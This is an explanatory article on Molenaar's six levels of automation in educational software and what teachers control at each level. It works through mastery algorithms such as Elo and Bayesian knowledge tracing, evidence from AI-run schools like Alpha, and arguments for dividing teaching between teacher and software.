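# Levels of automation in educational AI and the teacher's control

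## The six levels of automation and what teachers control at each

Teaching software ranges from programs that show a teacher how a class is doing to programs that teach a subject with no teacher involved. Researchers place these programs on a scale of *levels of automation*, from 0 to 5, according to how much of the organising of learning the software does without a teacher acting. At level 0 it does none, and at level 5 it does all of it. The higher the level, the less *teacher control* remains. Teacher control is a teacher's effective power to decide what to teach, to whom, how, when and with what feedback, and to change the software's decisions. A teacher who is allowed to reverse a decision but never sees it has little effective control over it.

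People disagree about how much teaching schools should automate. Some would let software run instruction because it can adjust to every student at once. Some would divide the work between teacher and software, and others would keep every teaching decision with the teacher. These positions are hard to compare without knowing which decisions each would hand over to software. Inge Molenaar, professor of education and artificial intelligence at Radboud University in the Netherlands, introduced the six levels for this purpose in *Personalisation of learning* (2021), a chapter in an OECD report on digital education. Molenaar's 2022 article *Towards hybrid human-AI learning technologies* proposes them as part of a common language for researchers, teachers, companies and policymakers.

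### The decisions in a lesson

Even in an ordinary lesson, somebody has to set the goal, order the topics, choose the tasks, give feedback, set the pace, group the students and assess what they have learned. Teachers make some of these decisions when planning the lesson and some when reviewing it afterwards. The part that happens during the lesson is called its *enactment*, and most of what follows is about that.

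A teacher who makes such a decision well uses *professional judgement*, meaning that they choose what to do for particular students in a particular situation, have reasons for the choice, and can answer for it. In a *hybrid arrangement*, the teacher and the software each make some of the decisions, and control can pass between them. In an *override*, the teacher reverses or changes something the software has decided or proposed.

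### Detect, diagnose, act

Molenaar divides the work of adaptive software into three functions. The software *detects* by recording what students do, usually their answers and response times, though researchers have also tried recording heart rate, eye movements and voice in laboratories. It *diagnoses* by inferring a student's state from those records, above all what the student knows. It *acts* by choosing a response, such as an easier problem or a hint.

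Snappet, a Dutch practice program, diagnoses students with Elo, a rating method from chess. In its standard form, every student and every problem has a rating, and the gap between the two gives an expected score E between 0 (certain to fail) and 1 (certain to succeed). After each answer, the student's rating changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and K sets how fast ratings change. If student and problem have equal ratings, E is 0.5, so with K at 20 a right answer adds 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 10. The software can then pick a problem rated close to the student's new rating.

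Acting is the hardest function to automate. A program may have a good estimate that a student cannot add fractions and still have little basis for choosing a response. There are endless possible responses, as the OECD chapter points out, and only limited evidence about which of them works in which circumstances. Software can avoid this problem by stopping after the diagnosis and putting its estimates on a *dashboard*, a screen that shows a teacher what students are doing and what the software infers about them. The teacher then decides what to do. Two programs can therefore record and infer the same things but sit near opposite ends of the scale, because the level depends largely on who acts on the diagnosis.

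### Step, task and curriculum

Software can act on a single step within a problem, on the choice of problem, or on the order of topics. Kurt VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006) gave the standard account of steps and tasks. A task is an activity of several minutes, usually a whole problem, that a student could skip or swap for another. A step is an action on the screen that helps to complete the task. If the task is 3/4 + 1/6, writing 9/12 + 2/12 is one step and writing 11/12 is the next. VanLehn describes a tutoring system as two nested loops. The outer loop picks the next task. The inner loop runs once for each step the student takes and can give hints and feedback.

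Decisions about the curriculum, such as whether equivalent fractions come before addition and when a student should go back to them, are larger in scale. *Adaptive learning software* selects tasks or topics using a running estimate of what each student knows. An *intelligent tutoring system* does this and also responds to each step of a student's work.

The outer loop can leave control in quite different hands. VanLehn lists four common designs:

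- The student picks the next task from a menu.
- The software assigns tasks in a fixed sequence, so whoever wrote the sequence has already made the choice.
- The software keeps a student on a unit until the student has mastered it.
- The software matches each task to the skills a student has and lacks. It might pick a problem that needs many mastered skills and just two new ones.

Mastery rules suit self-paced courses but fit badly with a class that has to go through the year together. VanLehn calls it a common mistake to build an elaborate outer loop and then find that teachers cannot use it because their students must stay together.

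Teachers can also have some control earlier, when the software is designed. Whether a step counts as wrong depends on the purpose of the teaching. A student who adds 3/4 and 1/6 by converting them to 18/24 and 4/24 uses a longer method than necessary to get the right answer, and somebody has to decide how the program should treat that. VanLehn thinks course instructors usually have to settle such questions, and so should belong to the development team. Instructors may disagree, as they did over Sherlock, a program that taught electronics troubleshooting to Air Force technicians. Instructors at two bases classified the same actions differently because the bases valued time and the cost of parts differently. Sherlock's feedback therefore described the trade-off instead of calling the action wrong.

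### The six levels

Molenaar's model combines two questions, who acts and who monitors, and adds a third about whether the software has to call the teacher back.

| Level | Who acts | Who monitors | Must the software call the teacher back? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Teacher only | Teacher | Teacher | No | None: technology has no organising role |
| 1. Teacher assistance | Teacher, using information from the software | Teacher | No | Learning management systems, dashboards |
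| 2. Partial automation | Teacher, apart from specific tasks handed to the software | Teacher, at all times | No | Snappet |
| 3. Conditional automation | Software, for a broad set of tasks; teacher for the rest | Teacher, with alerts from the software | Yes, whenever it reaches the limits of what it does well | Cognitive Tutor |
| 4. High automation | Software, within one subject | Nobody, as a rule | Only in exceptional cases | MathSpring |
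| 5. Full automation | Software, in every subject | No human | No | None yet; Alelo, a language-learning program, may develop in this direction |

Control passes from teacher to technology between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the teacher runs the lesson and assigns tasks to the software. From level 3, the software runs a large part of the lesson and the teacher intervenes when needed. Molenaar's level 3 teacher still has a central role in organising the lesson, though, and still monitors how the software performs. At this level, the software needs some ability to detect when it can't handle a situation. For example, it has to notify the teacher when a student isn't progressing at the expected speed, so that the teacher can find out why.

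The Dutch national education lab for AI (NOLAI) distinguishes these two levels more simply. In its reference framework (NOLAI, 2022), software at partial automation carries out one form of adaptation (step, task or curriculum), while software at conditional automation combines several. NOLAI numbers its levels from 1 to 6, so its level 4 is Molenaar's level 3.

The test does not determine the level in every case. Molenaar says that Snappet automates feedback on answers, selection of problems, and the decision to move on to the next topic. These cover all three scales, yet Molenaar places the program at partial automation. Assigning a level apparently also requires judging how much of the lesson the teacher still organises.

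### Where the scale comes from

Molenaar took the six levels from the car industry, which had built on earlier research into how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four kinds of function, each to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. "Detect" and "diagnose" correspond closely to the first two functions, and "act" covers the other two.

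The model by Parasuraman and colleagues was a tool for deciding what to automate. A designer picks a degree of automation for each function and then checks how it affects the human operator. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* lists the problems to look for: mental workload, complacency, poorer awareness of the situation and loss of skill. If they are too serious, the designer changes the degree and checks again. This procedure is based on the observation by Parasuraman and colleagues that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a teacher who lets software choose problems for students now has to supervise the software.

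The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Molenaar's levels have nearly the same names, but two of them differ in substance.

Molenaar's model differs from the SAE scale for driving automation at level 1. SAE leaves out systems that only inform, alert or warn the driver, because they do not change the driver's role. That rule would exclude teacher dashboards, which are a main example of level 1 in Molenaar's model. A school that moves from level 0 to level 1 therefore gives up no control over teaching decisions, although its teachers may decide differently with better information.

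Level 3 also differs between cars and classrooms. In a car at this level, the system monitors the road and the human only has to respond to a request to intervene, according to Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*. In Molenaar's model, the teacher keeps monitoring. Level 3 therefore requires more of a teacher than of a driver, and a school that takes the analogy literally could wrongly conclude that its teachers may stop monitoring until the software alerts them.

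The SAE driving standard defines each role by what the design expects a person to do, regardless of what they do. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. In the same way, a program that relies on a teacher's monitoring remains at level 2 even if no teacher opens the dashboard. The level describes the intended division of work, so it doesn't by itself show how much control a teacher has in practice.

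### One lesson at each level

Take an invented class of 28 ten-year-olds who are learning to add fractions with different denominators.

At level 0 the teacher explains the method at the board, sets everyone the same 15 problems, walks round the room and marks the work afterwards.

At level 1 the students do the same problems on tablets. Halfway through, the dashboard shows that 11 of the 28 have answered 2/5 to the problem 1/2 + 1/3, which means they added the top numbers and the bottom numbers. The teacher calls those 11 to the front for a second explanation. The teacher still makes every decision, but might have made this one a day later without the dashboard.

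At level 2 the teacher explains the method, and then the software chooses the problems, giving each student a different sequence. If each student in a class of 28 does 15 problems, the software makes 420 choices in one lesson, far more than a teacher could make one by one. These choices are small, however, and the teacher still decides what the lesson is about, who needs more explanation and when the class moves on. The teacher can also override the selection and give everyone the same problem to discuss.

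At level 3 the software responds to each step as well. It points out a missing common denominator before the student has finished, and it moves students to the next skill once it estimates that they have mastered the current one. By the end of the lesson the 28 students are at many different points in the material. The software flags three who have stopped making progress. The teacher sits down with one of them and finds that the student can add fractions but has trouble reading the word problems. The software correctly flagged that the student needed help, but its estimate of fraction skills could not have shown why.

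At level 4 the software teaches the whole topic. It helps students choose goals, explains the method, gives practice and feedback, and checks the result. The teacher is not expected to watch, but might get a message if a student keeps failing the same unit.

At level 5, the software also decides whether a student works on fractions or reading on a given day, and for how long, which leaves no role for the teacher.

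| Decision | Levels 0 and 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Teacher | Teacher | Teacher | Software with the student, within maths | Software |
| Order of topics | Teacher | Teacher | Teacher | Software | Software |
| Choice of task | Teacher | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Feedback | Teacher | Teacher | Software; teacher for flagged students | Software | Software |
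| Pace | Teacher | Teacher | Software | Software | Software |
| Grouping | Teacher | Teacher | Teacher | None: students work alone | None: students work alone |
| Assessment | Teacher | Teacher | Software for the running estimate; teacher for the test | Software | Software |

The row for grouping looks odd because most adaptive software is designed for individual students, while most schools teach groups. The OECD chapter describes this mismatch as one obstacle to wider use of the software in schools. It also describes programs that adapt to individual students within a curriculum the whole class follows at one pace.

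Students hardly appear in the table, although they can also make some of these decisions, for example when a program lets them choose from a menu of tasks. This omission is a general weakness of work in this tradition. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) observes that research on combining human and artificial intelligence in classrooms is mostly about teachers and often leaves out students' views.

### One product at several levels

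A car can have several automated features, and SAE assigns the level to whichever feature is engaged at the time. The level of teaching software also depends on the feature in use. Snappet is at partial automation when it selects a problem and at teacher assistance when it shows a teacher the progress of the class. Cognitive Tutor is at conditional automation while it guides a student through a problem, but at teacher assistance when it gives teachers planning reports.

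A single task can also be split between software and people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of finding students who need help. In many of the systems it covers, software does all the analysis, and people work out why a student needs help and what help to give. "Level 3" therefore refers to the most automated thing a product does, and researchers dispute whether a single scale is enough.

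A tool's level of automation is also a poor guide to how sophisticated its software is. *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026) reports that 37% of teachers in a 2024 survey used *generative AI*, which produces text, images or other content on request, for their work, for example to summarise a topic or help plan a lesson. A teacher who asks a chatbot for a fractions worksheet, corrects it and decides which students should have it has kept the decisions, so this use belongs low on the scale however capable the chatbot is. Snappet, by contrast, takes over a decision from the teacher using Elo ratings, which need only simple arithmetic.

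If a student asks the same chatbot for help at home, however, it may choose the explanation, the next exercise and the feedback, while the teacher neither acts nor monitors. That resembles level 4 for as long as the conversation lasts, although no school chose it. Ma et al. (2026) apply the six levels to this situation in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* and argue that both control and information may move away from teachers when students learn in chats that teachers cannot easily see or interpret.

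### Level 5 and the purposes of school

According to Molenaar, most of the technology widely used in schools in 2021 was at levels 1 and 2. Research has concentrated on higher levels. *Teacher–AI Collaboration and the Professionalization of Teachers in the Age of Automation* (Costache, Verhoeff and Gorissen, 2026) reviewed 39 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and found mostly intermediate to high levels, with teachers interpreting or monitoring the software's output. The tools researchers chose to study may not be the ones schools use.

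In *I, teacher*, an opinion piece for the English newspaper Schools Week, Tony Staneff independently adapted the driving levels to education. Staneff, who founded the teaching-materials company White Rose Education, puts most English schools between stages 0 and 3. At the top stage, software would handle even the social and emotional side of learning. Staneff once doubted this would ever happen, but recent progress in generative AI has made almost anything seem possible, and a worldwide teacher shortage gives schools a reason to want it.

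Molenaar is more cautious and warns that full automation may never be appropriate for education. One reason is that in 2021 software could match a good human tutor only in narrow, well-structured subjects such as maths. This reason is now dated, since general chatbots can discuss any subject on the timetable. The other reasons do not depend on what software can do. Schools have aims well beyond tutoring in subject knowledge, so a program could teach every subject superbly and still leave much of a school's work undone. Teachers are also responsible for their students' well-being, and Molenaar asks what would become of that responsibility, and of teachers' duty to justify what they do, if software steered all of a student's learning. A parent who asked why a child had spent a month on fractions could get an explanation from the software, but there would be no teacher who had made the decision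 and could answer for it.

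## The case for letting software run instruction

Supporters of high automation point out that one teacher cannot explain, check and correct for 28 students at the same moment, so at any point in the lesson many of them are waiting, repeating what they already know, or practising a mistake. Software at levels 3 to 5 can respond to all 28 at once. Supporters argue that if it responds about as well as a good tutor would, students learn less when these decisions are left to the teacher.

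Pace is the most familiar part of the argument. Students who never grasped equivalent fractions have to sit through the same lesson on adding fractions as students who could already add them last year. MacKenzie Price co-founded Alpha School, a network of American private schools where software teaches the academic subjects, after her oldest daughter grew bored in public school and felt held back, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Alpha's model moves students back as well as forward. Unbound Academy's *2024 Charter School Application* (2024), a proposal by Alpha's founders for a publicly funded online school in Arkansas, describes placing students in lessons two or three grades below their own until they have filled the gaps, which a teacher could do only by running several lessons at once.

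Delayed feedback is another problem. A student who adds fractions by adding the top numbers and the bottom numbers can get 15 problems wrong in the same way before a teacher marks the work. Sal Khan, who founded the online-learning nonprofit Khan Academy, points out in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that a teacher with 30 students cannot sit next to each of them to catch mistakes as they happen. Software can give feedback immediately, and it can also keep a far more detailed record of each student. In Krudy and Miller's *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, Carl Hendrick, a learning scientist at Alpha, describes software that records hundreds of data points, such as how long a student paused and whether they guessed their way through five multiple-choice questions, and combines them over weeks and months.

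Hendrick's main argument is that software can make teaching more consistent. In Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*, he says that the quality of teaching often varies more within schools than between them, and that the public would not accept such differences among doctors or dentists. A school cannot copy its best teacher into every room, but a company can update its software in every classroom at once when research or the curriculum changes. Errors in the software spread just as widely. Former employees told the news site 404 Media that Alpha's AI had generated faulty lesson plans, which sometimes did "more harm than good" according to internal documents (Arshad, 2026, *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day*).

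The last argument is that software could make individual instruction affordable for more students. One-to-one tutoring would deal with pace and delay, but it is too expensive for most families and schools. Software spreads the cost of development over every student who uses it. This matters most where there are too few qualified teachers. In a school with no physics teacher, software only has to improve on what students get now, not match good physics lessons. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in Bailey and Warner's *AI Tutors* (2024) that books and the internet gave people information but left them to interpret and apply it, whereas generative AI offers, on demand, some of the expertise needed to do so. Khan adds that richer families will always find tutors, so a ban on AI in schools would hurt the students who have no alternative.

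This is probably the hardest part of the case to rebut. But the best-known schools that work this way are a poor test of it, since some Alpha campuses charge $75,000 a year.

### From teaching machines to a tutor for every student

In the 1950s the American psychologist B. F. Skinner built teaching machines that presented one question at a time and let the student see at once whether the answer was right. According to the OECD chapter, these machines were the origin of the template that long dominated AI in education, in which one student learns from one smart machine without a teacher.

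In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with their own expert tutor scored two *standard deviations* (SD) higher than students in conventional classes. One SD is the typical spread of scores among students, so the average tutored student would do better than about 98% of the conventional class. Bloom wanted to know how schools could get the same effect while teaching groups. Developers of teaching software have offered their products as the answer ever since.

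VanLehn's 2011 review of tutoring studies gave a lower estimate than Bloom's for human tutors, about 0.75 SD, which would put the average tutored student ahead of roughly 77% of untutored students. The review also found that well-developed intelligent tutoring systems could be as effective as human tutors. Software had therefore already come close to the benefit of human tutoring, at least in narrow, well-structured subjects. Alpha's founders still cited Bloom's two-SD figure as grounds for their model in the Arkansas proposal and in a similar one for Utah, Unbound Academy's *New Charter School Proposal Application*.

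Khan also cited Bloom's study when he predicted that AI could turn average students into outstanding ones, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. In a 2023 TED talk, he spoke of "giving every student on the planet an artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor". Khan Academy's version is Khanmigo, a chatbot that helps students work towards an answer instead of supplying it. Its use grew from about 40,000 students in 2023 to nearly a million, according to *Sal Khan*, a news item from the McGraw Prize, an education award that Khan won in 2012.

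Khan has since written that the first version of Khanmigo did not change learning as much as many people had hoped. Students had to notice that they needed help and know how to ask for it. The newer version prompts them to explain how they got their answers. Khan also concedes that AI is still not good at producing lessons in real time that match curriculum standards, and that it works better with material written by people.

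Khan told Fortune that teachers will always play a critical role. He would have the AI give immediate feedback on each problem, while the teacher encourages discouraged students and works with small groups that need more help. This is level 2 or 3, since the teacher still runs the class and watches who is stuck. Khan's promise of a tutor for every student is therefore narrower than Alpha's claim that software can take over the academic teaching of a whole school.

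### How software decides that a student may move on

Teaching at an individual pace only works if the software can tell when a student is ready for the next skill. Cognitive Tutor, the maths program in Molenaar's level 3, does this with *Bayesian knowledge tracing*. The company Carnegie Learning now sells the program as MATHia. Albert Corbett and John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University published the method in 1995. It assumes that a student either knows a skill, such as finding a common denominator, or does not, and it keeps a running estimate L of the probability that the student knows it. Four numbers have to be set for each skill:

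- The prior is the value of L before the first question.
- The learning rate T is the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it while working on a question.
- The slip rate S is the chance that a student who knows the skill still gets the question wrong.
- The guess rate G is the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill gets it right anyway.

After each answer the software updates L in two steps. First it takes account of the answer:

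Right answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

Wrong answer: L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

Then it allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill:

New L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Suppose the prior is 0.30, the learning rate 0.10, the slip rate 0.10 and the guess rate 0.20, and the student gets the first question right. There are two ways this could have happened. The student may have known the skill and not slipped, which has a probability of 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. Or the student may not have known it and guessed, which has a probability of 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. So the probability that the student knew the skill is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. Adding a tenth of the remaining 0.34 gives 0.69. Two more right answers have this effect:

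| Right answer | L before | L′ after the answer | New L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.300 | 0.659 | 0.693 |
| Second | 0.693 | 0.910 | 0.919 |
| Third | 0.919 | 0.981 | 0.983 |

The third answer raises the estimate above 0.95, Corbett and Anderson's threshold for mastery, and the software moves on to the next skill. If the third answer had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.63, and the student would have needed two more right answers to pass.

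The threshold replaces a teacher's routine judgement of whether a particular student has practised enough. The designers chose 0.95 here, and nothing about fractions makes it the right number. At 0.90, the same student would have moved on after two questions. The other settings also affect how much practice is required. With a guess rate of 0.50, which would suit true-or-false questions, a student needs six right answers in a row to reach 0.95. A higher threshold makes students who already know the skill do more practice, while a lower one lets more students move on without knowing it. A teacher might weigh these effects differently for an anxious student, or for a topic that the next month's work depends on.

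Supporters would reply that a teacher rarely has the information to make this decision well. With 28 students and 20 skills, a teacher would have to keep 560 estimates up to date. The software also applies the same explicit rule to everybody, so if the company publishes the threshold, anyone who thinks it is wrong can at least see what it is.

The estimate still covers less than "mastery" usually means. The standard model leaves out forgetting, so a student who reaches 0.98 in June still has 0.98 in September. It also measures success only on the program's own questions. Greg Kestin, the lead author of a Harvard trial of an AI tutor, warned in Scientific American of "brittle knowledge", which students can use only under the conditions in which they learned it.

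Alpha's founders proposed simpler rules for Arkansas. Students would typically need 90% on a test before moving on, compared with the 60% the state requires on many exams. In IXL, a commercial practice program, they would need a score of 100. IXL's makers decide how a student earns that score, but the school would choose to require it. The founders said that if only 85% of students were mastering fractions, the school might split the topic into smaller skills, add visual models and perhaps lower the requirement slightly. Staff would therefore keep some control over the threshold, but they would use it to adjust a topic for the whole school, which is different from a teacher judging that one student is ready.

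### Schools where software does the academic teaching

Alpha began in Austin, Texas, in 2014. Arshad, citing the New York Times, reports that it now has about 1,500 students on roughly 50 campuses. Its platform, TimeBack, assigns each student about two hours of work a day in various apps. Government Technology reports that the day at Unbound Academy, an online charter school in Arizona that uses the same model, includes four 25-minute sessions on maths, science, language and reading. Workshops and projects fill most of the remaining time.

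The software is fairly conventional. Dan Goldhaber, an education researcher at the University of Washington who saw Alpha's maths teaching, told Scientific American that it resembled established adaptive programs such as IXL. Christodoulou (2026), in *The great Alpha debate*, was impressed that Alpha had used Math Academy, an app that explicitly applies research on how people learn. In her experience, many Silicon Valley education products ignore that research. The Arkansas proposal went further than ordinary practice software by including webcam tracking of students' emotions. The team behind it planned to start with grade 4 because they did not yet have confidence in their English curriculum for younger children.

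Alpha calls the adults in its classrooms guides. Their main job is to motivate students, and they do not plan lessons or mark homework. In the Arkansas plan, they would also watch the software's data, help struggling students individually, and coach students in setting goals. Reading specialists would teach those who had fallen behind in reading. The founders promised to pay guides up to twice the local average, which suggests they did not see this as minor work. To qualify for promotion, though, a guide would need at least 90% of their students to meet academic proficiency standards, and those results would depend heavily on decisions the software makes.

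David Game College, a private school in central London, began a similar programme in September 2024 for students preparing for GCSEs, the exams that most English students take at 16. The Manila Times (2025) called it Britain's first teacherless AI classroom, but according to David Game College's *10 Key Facts about the new GCSE AI Programme*, each group has three learning coaches for at most 20 students. The college now calls the course the Sabrewing Programme and charges British students £27,000 a year. David Game College's *GCSE and A Level AI Programme* describes who does what in the current programme, and the table compares this with the Arkansas plan.

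| Decision | Alpha's model (Arkansas plan) | Sabrewing Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of lessons and tasks | Software, with some choice for the student | Software |
| When to move on | Software, at a threshold the school sets | Software, once the student has mastered the topic |
| Extra help | Guides and reading specialists | Coaches, and subject teachers as exams approach |
| Personal goals | Student with a guide | Student with a mentor, at least once a week |
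| Marking | Mostly software | Software, with subject teachers for practice exams |
| Afternoons | Workshops on life skills | Workshops, and practicals with subject teachers |

The software both schools use for the morning subjects matches level 4 on Molenaar's scale because it controls the order of topics as well as tasks, feedback and pace. Adults still monitor it and step in, which is a feature of level 3, and neither school is at level 5.

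### Results and selection

Alpha's best-known claim is that its students learn twice as fast as others. Piper (2026), in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, explains how the company calculates this. Alpha's students take MAP Growth, a standardised test, several times a year. A third-grader who starts at the 50th percentile in reading might be expected to gain 7 points between fall and winter, the median for such students. If this student gains 14, Alpha calls it "2x growth".

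This kind of ratio can become very large when the expected gain is small. A ninth-grader at the 90th percentile in reading is expected to gain only 0.23 points from fall to spring. A gain of 2 points is within normal random variation, but it counts as nearly nine times the expected growth. If the school averages that student with one who grew at the expected rate, it gets about five times the expected growth for the pair. An Alpha parent, Peter Naimoli, alleges that the company averages across students in this way. Alpha also gives students large prizes for doing well on the tests. Piper nevertheless thinks students who suit the programme probably learn more than they would elsewhere, though not nearly twice as much.

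The Arkansas proposal reports 2.4 times normal growth for all students and 3.6 times for the top two-thirds. If these are plain averages over the same students, the bottom third would have made almost no progress on this measure, because the top two-thirds alone account for the overall figure (two-thirds of 3.6 is 2.4).

In October 2026 the New York Times published an analysis of Alpha's internal data. Arshad reports that only 42% of students met the goal of double growth in both maths and reading. About half of the students from kindergarten to grade 8 missed it in maths, and about a fifth missed it in reading. Among private-school students who started the year at or below the national 50th percentile in maths, 37% met it by winter. Riley (2026), in *The future of education isn’t here*, takes this as proof that Alpha's central claim is false, and adds that students rush through the software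 to earn points they can spend. The claim does not describe what most students get. But some students at any school gain twice the median, and without knowing how many, we can't easily judge whether 42% is a good result.

Alpha's absolute scores look much better. An analysis that Alpha School published under the name of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking, describes the school's 2025–26 growth as "extraordinary by any national benchmark". But high scores may largely reflect who attends. Only about a fifth of Alpha's private-school students started the year in the lower half of the national distribution for maths. Some of the others may owe their position to earlier years at Alpha, but most families cannot afford its fees, and those who can tend to have children who do well anywhere. According to Meyer in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, Alpha also looks for "coachability", which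 includes being excited about the school's model and willing to take feedback. An ordinary public school cannot turn children away for lacking it.

Comparing growth instead of scores removes only part of this problem. Libby Hills, who runs the research firm EdTechnical, told Krudy and Miller that Alpha's comparisons adjust only for students' scores at the start of the autumn term. Two students with the same score in September can differ in motivation, help at home and interest in the prizes. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the MAP tests, says in Scientific American that such reports cannot show which policy or programme produced a score. Alpha has not released the underlying data.

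Results from publicly funded schools are less affected by selection for wealth, and they are much worse. The founders of Unbound Academy in Arizona predicted that 65% of students would be proficient in English and 60% in maths. In preliminary state test results from its first year, the figures were 28% and 10%, according to an investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica. At Texas Preparatory School, a charter school in Austin that adopted Alpha's platform, an Alpha leader said that 50% to 60% of students had begun passing state exams. According to state figures, the share who passed at the lowest level rose from 19% to 21%, while the share at grade level fell from 10% to zero.

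The results from these schools don't isolate the software's effect either. One was a new online school, and the other already faced possible closure over low scores and failed audits when Alpha arrived. Nobody knows how the same students would have done with ordinary teaching. But the results do contradict the founders' claim that the model is effective for all students.

There is even less evidence from David Game College. The college reports that 35% of its GCSE grades in 2025 were in the top band, 9 to 7, compared with 21.9% nationally (David Game College, 2025). These figures cover all the college's GCSE students, so they are weak evidence of how those taught by software performed. The programme's intake might also lower its results. Education Today's *London school launches UK’s first teacherless classroom* reports that it accepts students who find classrooms too easy, but also those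 who find them too hard or who struggle with isolation when they study at home.

### The rest of education

Molenaar's point that schools aim at more than subject knowledge would still apply even with better test results. Gerald LeTendre, who studies education policy at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that Alpha's basic premise isn't wrong, but that good tutoring and good teaching are different things. He knows of no evidence that AI tutoring alone can give students everything they get from a classroom. Besides explaining fractions to one student, as a tutor can, a teacher gets a class of 28 to listen to each other, disagree politely and finish something together.

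Proponents reply that automation makes room for this. Price told Krudy and Miller that AI handles lesson plans and assessments so that students have more time for human connection and life skills. In the Arkansas proposal, the founders answered worries about a narrow education by pointing to the afternoons, which would include arts, music, languages and physical education, as well as workshops on subjects such as public speaking and managing money. On this view, a teacher who spends the day explaining and marking has too little time left for what only a person can do.

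The reply holds only if the academic work fits into two hours. Alpha's students work longer if they miss their targets, so those who struggle most may have the least of the afternoon left. Arshad notes that guides and parents told Wired that students were still doing school work late at night to reach their targets. Alpha says Wired's central claims are wrong. In Houston, where two public schools are trying the software, the superintendent said students had spent more time on the apps than planned and had less time for other activities.

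What the adults know also matters. Kelly Miller, a Harvard professor and co-author of the trial with Kestin, uses AI and recorded lectures to cover basic material, which frees class time for harder work in her own subject. Alpha's guides generally aren't trained educators, so they may spend their time on encouragement and projects but not on a deeper discussion of the science their students studied that morning. Miller likes adaptive learning and calls it the future of education, but she asks "what's the point?" if there is no relationship between teacher and student.

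David Game College seems to have moved somewhat toward Miller's position. Before the pilot began, it announced in *The Concept* that students "will not have teachers". In the programme for September 2026, software still teaches each topic, but subject teachers run the practicals and revision classes, mark the practice exams, and help students individually as the real exams get closer.

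## The case for dividing the work between teacher and software

David Game College now shares its teaching between software and subject teachers. Supporters of hybrid arrangements want schools to plan this division from the start, because teachers and software are good at different things. Software can check and record every step that 28 students take. A teacher can notice that a student who usually works hard has stopped trying, ask why, and decide to put off fractions for a day. If each decision goes to whichever is better placed to make it, students should learn more than they would from either alone.

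Researchers call this idea complementarity. Molenaar and a group around Kenneth Holstein and Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University have developed it furthest for schools. Molenaar adds that the division of work should not be fixed. The OECD chapter defines a hybrid system by its moving boundary between human and machine decisions. At level 3, for example, control passes to the teacher when a student stops making progress, and back to the software once the teacher has dealt with the problem.

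*Requirements and challenges for hybrid intelligence*, a case study in education, contrasts the field's older aim of automating tutoring as far as possible with systems meant to extend what people can do. Ninaus and Sailer (2022), in *Closing the loop*, see room for shared decisions at every stage, from recording data to adapting the teaching. There is also a practical reason to involve teachers. Molenaar notes that they often feel pushed out by intelligent tutoring systems, which may explain why few schools use these systems even though they improve learning.

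But putting a person and a machine together doesn't guarantee a better result. Holstein and Aleven (2021), in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, cite a study in which radiologists working with AI made better diagnoses than either the radiologists or the AI alone. In another study they cite, online workers who helped a model predict criminal risk did worse than the model by itself. In a third, people who could see more of how a model worked became worse at catching its errors, apparently because they had too much to take in. Holstein and Aleven conclude that the human and the AI need different strengths, and that the human needs information they can use. The case for hybrid teaching therefore depends a good deal on how the teacher and software work together.

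### What teachers and software can give each other

Holstein, Aleven and Rummel, in *A Conceptual Framework for Human–AI Hybrid Adaptivity in Education* (2020), describe what such a partnership could consist of. In their framework, a person or program needs four things to adapt teaching to a student: a goal, some perception of what is going on, a range of possible actions, and a way of deciding which action fits which situation. Teacher and software can help each other with all four. The examples here apply the framework to the fractions class.

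| | How software can help the teacher | How the teacher can help the software |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Warn that a plan conflicts with good evidence about learning | Enter the date by which the class has to finish fractions |
| Perception | Flag a student who is stuck but has not raised a hand | Record that a student is having a hard time at home |
| Action | Run practice for 25 students while the teacher works with three | Write hints that the software gives to students who need them |
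| Decisions | Suggest a way to help a particular group | Replace an activity that the software has chosen |

A program's mastery rules can conflict with a school's timetable. According to Holstein and colleagues, teachers often respond by moving slower students on by hand, sometimes knowing that this may harm the students' learning. Software with no information about the schedule can't help with that choice. Suppose the class has to start decimals on Monday and six students are still below the mastery threshold for fractions. A program that had the date could use the last two lessons for the skills that later work depends on most and leave the rest for another time. In 2020 hardly anyone had tried to build such a program.

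Software can support a teacher's perception by providing information the teacher would otherwise lack, directing attention to part of it, or interpreting it. A count of hint requests leaves the interpretation to the teacher. A label such as "avoiding help" supplies most of the interpretation, which saves time but also gives the teacher less reason to think of another explanation. Holstein and colleagues leave open how software can guide a teacher's interpretation without weakening the teacher's ability to draw inferences.

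Supporters of dividing the work do not assume that the teacher is always right. An override can correct a poor choice by the software, but it can also undo a good one, as when a teacher moves a student on too early. This is a reason not to settle every disagreement in the teacher's favour, and a reason for software to show the likely drawbacks of an override.

By 2020, researchers had built many systems that help teachers notice things, but far fewer that can take in what a teacher knows. Systems that only send information to the teacher can still be useful, but they reflect only half of the argument for complementarity, because the software doesn't benefit from the teacher's knowledge.

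### Who does what in four arrangements

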